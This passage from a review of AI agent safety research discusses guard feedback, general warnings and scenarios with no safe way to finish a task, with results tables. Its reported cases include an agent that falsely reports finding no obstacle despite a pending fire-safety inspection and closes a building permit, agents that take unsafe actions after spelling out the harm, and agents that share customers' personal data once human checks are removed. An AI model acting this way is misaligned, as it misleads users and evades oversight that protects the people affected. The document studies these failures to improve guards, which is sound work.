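Zhao and colleagues then altered the feedback in the enforced version to test whether the agents used its content. In one condition they removed the explanation, the suggested actions, the relevant policies and the numerical score. In others they replaced the explanation with unrelated text or filler, or garbled its key words. They also reversed the whole prediction, so that dangerous actions appeared safe and safe ones dangerous.

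Unrelated feedback raised Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but cut its completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's safety score also rose and its completion score fell when the feedback was missing, unrelated or garbled, whereas both of Gemini's scores fell. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't reliably base their decisions on the content of predictions.

Part of this result has a simpler explanation. The researchers kept the original judgement of whether each action was risky, except when they reversed the prediction, so the system could still block risky actions when the agent received nonsense. The fall in completion suggests the agents did use the explanations, mainly to find an acceptable way to finish the task. This fits Mou and colleagues' finding that reasons help.

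The experiment can't show whether the agents used the score. The researchers never removed only the score, so its effect can't be separated from that of the explanation and the suggested actions.

The table compares normal feedback with the reversed version and with feedback from a sandbox. In the sandbox condition, the system ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened.

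| Feedback | Qwen: safety | Completion | GLM: safety | Completion | Gemini: safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

Reversing the predictions produced the best safety scores in the table, because the agents did so little that they had few chances to break a rule. A guard's safety score therefore means little without the completion score. More accurate feedback from the sandbox helped Gemini considerably but made little difference to the safety of the other two. The sandbox checked only one action at a time, so an agent could still break a rule later in the task.

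### General warnings

A developer could warn the agent to be careful instead of using a detector. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 scenarios, each with two different instructions. One was that the agent was trusted to work independently, and the other was that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited and that the agent must pay attention to the risks of its own actions.

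Across both versions, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. Most agents behaved more safely with the warning, but it helped less against misleading information and outside pressure, the risks most like prompt injection. Neither version used neutral wording, so some of the difference may come from the "trusted" instruction making agents less careful.

In one scenario, an agent had to update a building permit. A summary listed every inspection as passed, and the user pressed the agent to rely on it. The agent checked the original records, which showed that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. It then reported that it had found no obstacle, and closed the permit. A general reminder to be careful adds little here, because the agent had already seen the fact that should have stopped it.

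Jia and colleagues gave their warning in every run, so agents couldn't learn anything from it about a particular document. A detector's warning is more specific because it appears only when something looks wrong, but if the detector raises many false alarms, its warnings become nearly as uninformative. People ignore alarms that are often false, but none of these experiments tested whether agents do the same.

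### When there is no safe way to do the task

Even an agent that understands a risk may not know how to avoid it. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models records of partly finished tasks and asked for the next step. Many of the scenarios came in two versions, one where the agent could safely do what the user had asked and one where it couldn't and had to refuse, ask for confirmation or suggest something else. The test included no attackers and no detector.

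| Models | Unsafe actions: safe way exists | Unsafe actions: no safe way |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

AI judges decided which actions were unsafe. On a sample of 84 actions, their verdicts matched those of human annotators 79% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much. But the gap between the two kinds of scenario is large and appeared for all 20 models.

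Recognising the risk helped but didn't always prevent unsafe actions. When Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning spelled out the harm that could follow, about half of its actions were still unsafe. An agent might therefore accept from a "high" label or a score of 0.9 that an action is dangerous and still take it.

TRIAD's decisions give the agent the information it lacks in these scenarios. "Update" means there is a safe way to continue, and "refuse" means there isn't. A severity tier doesn't make this distinction, because a severe attack may be easy to remove from a task, while a moderately harmful request may have no safe version. Shang and colleagues didn't test guards, so it is unknown whether such instructions would close the gap they found.

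The researchers also took 86 cases in which an agent had acted safely and removed the opportunity for anyone to check the action before it took effect. The agent then acted unsafely in 45 of them. In one example, models that had at first held back from sharing customers' personal information shared it once the user had approved this in advance and was no longer available. If a detector's middle tier means "ask a person", code should hold the action until someone answers, because an agent that receives only the label may carry on without an answer.
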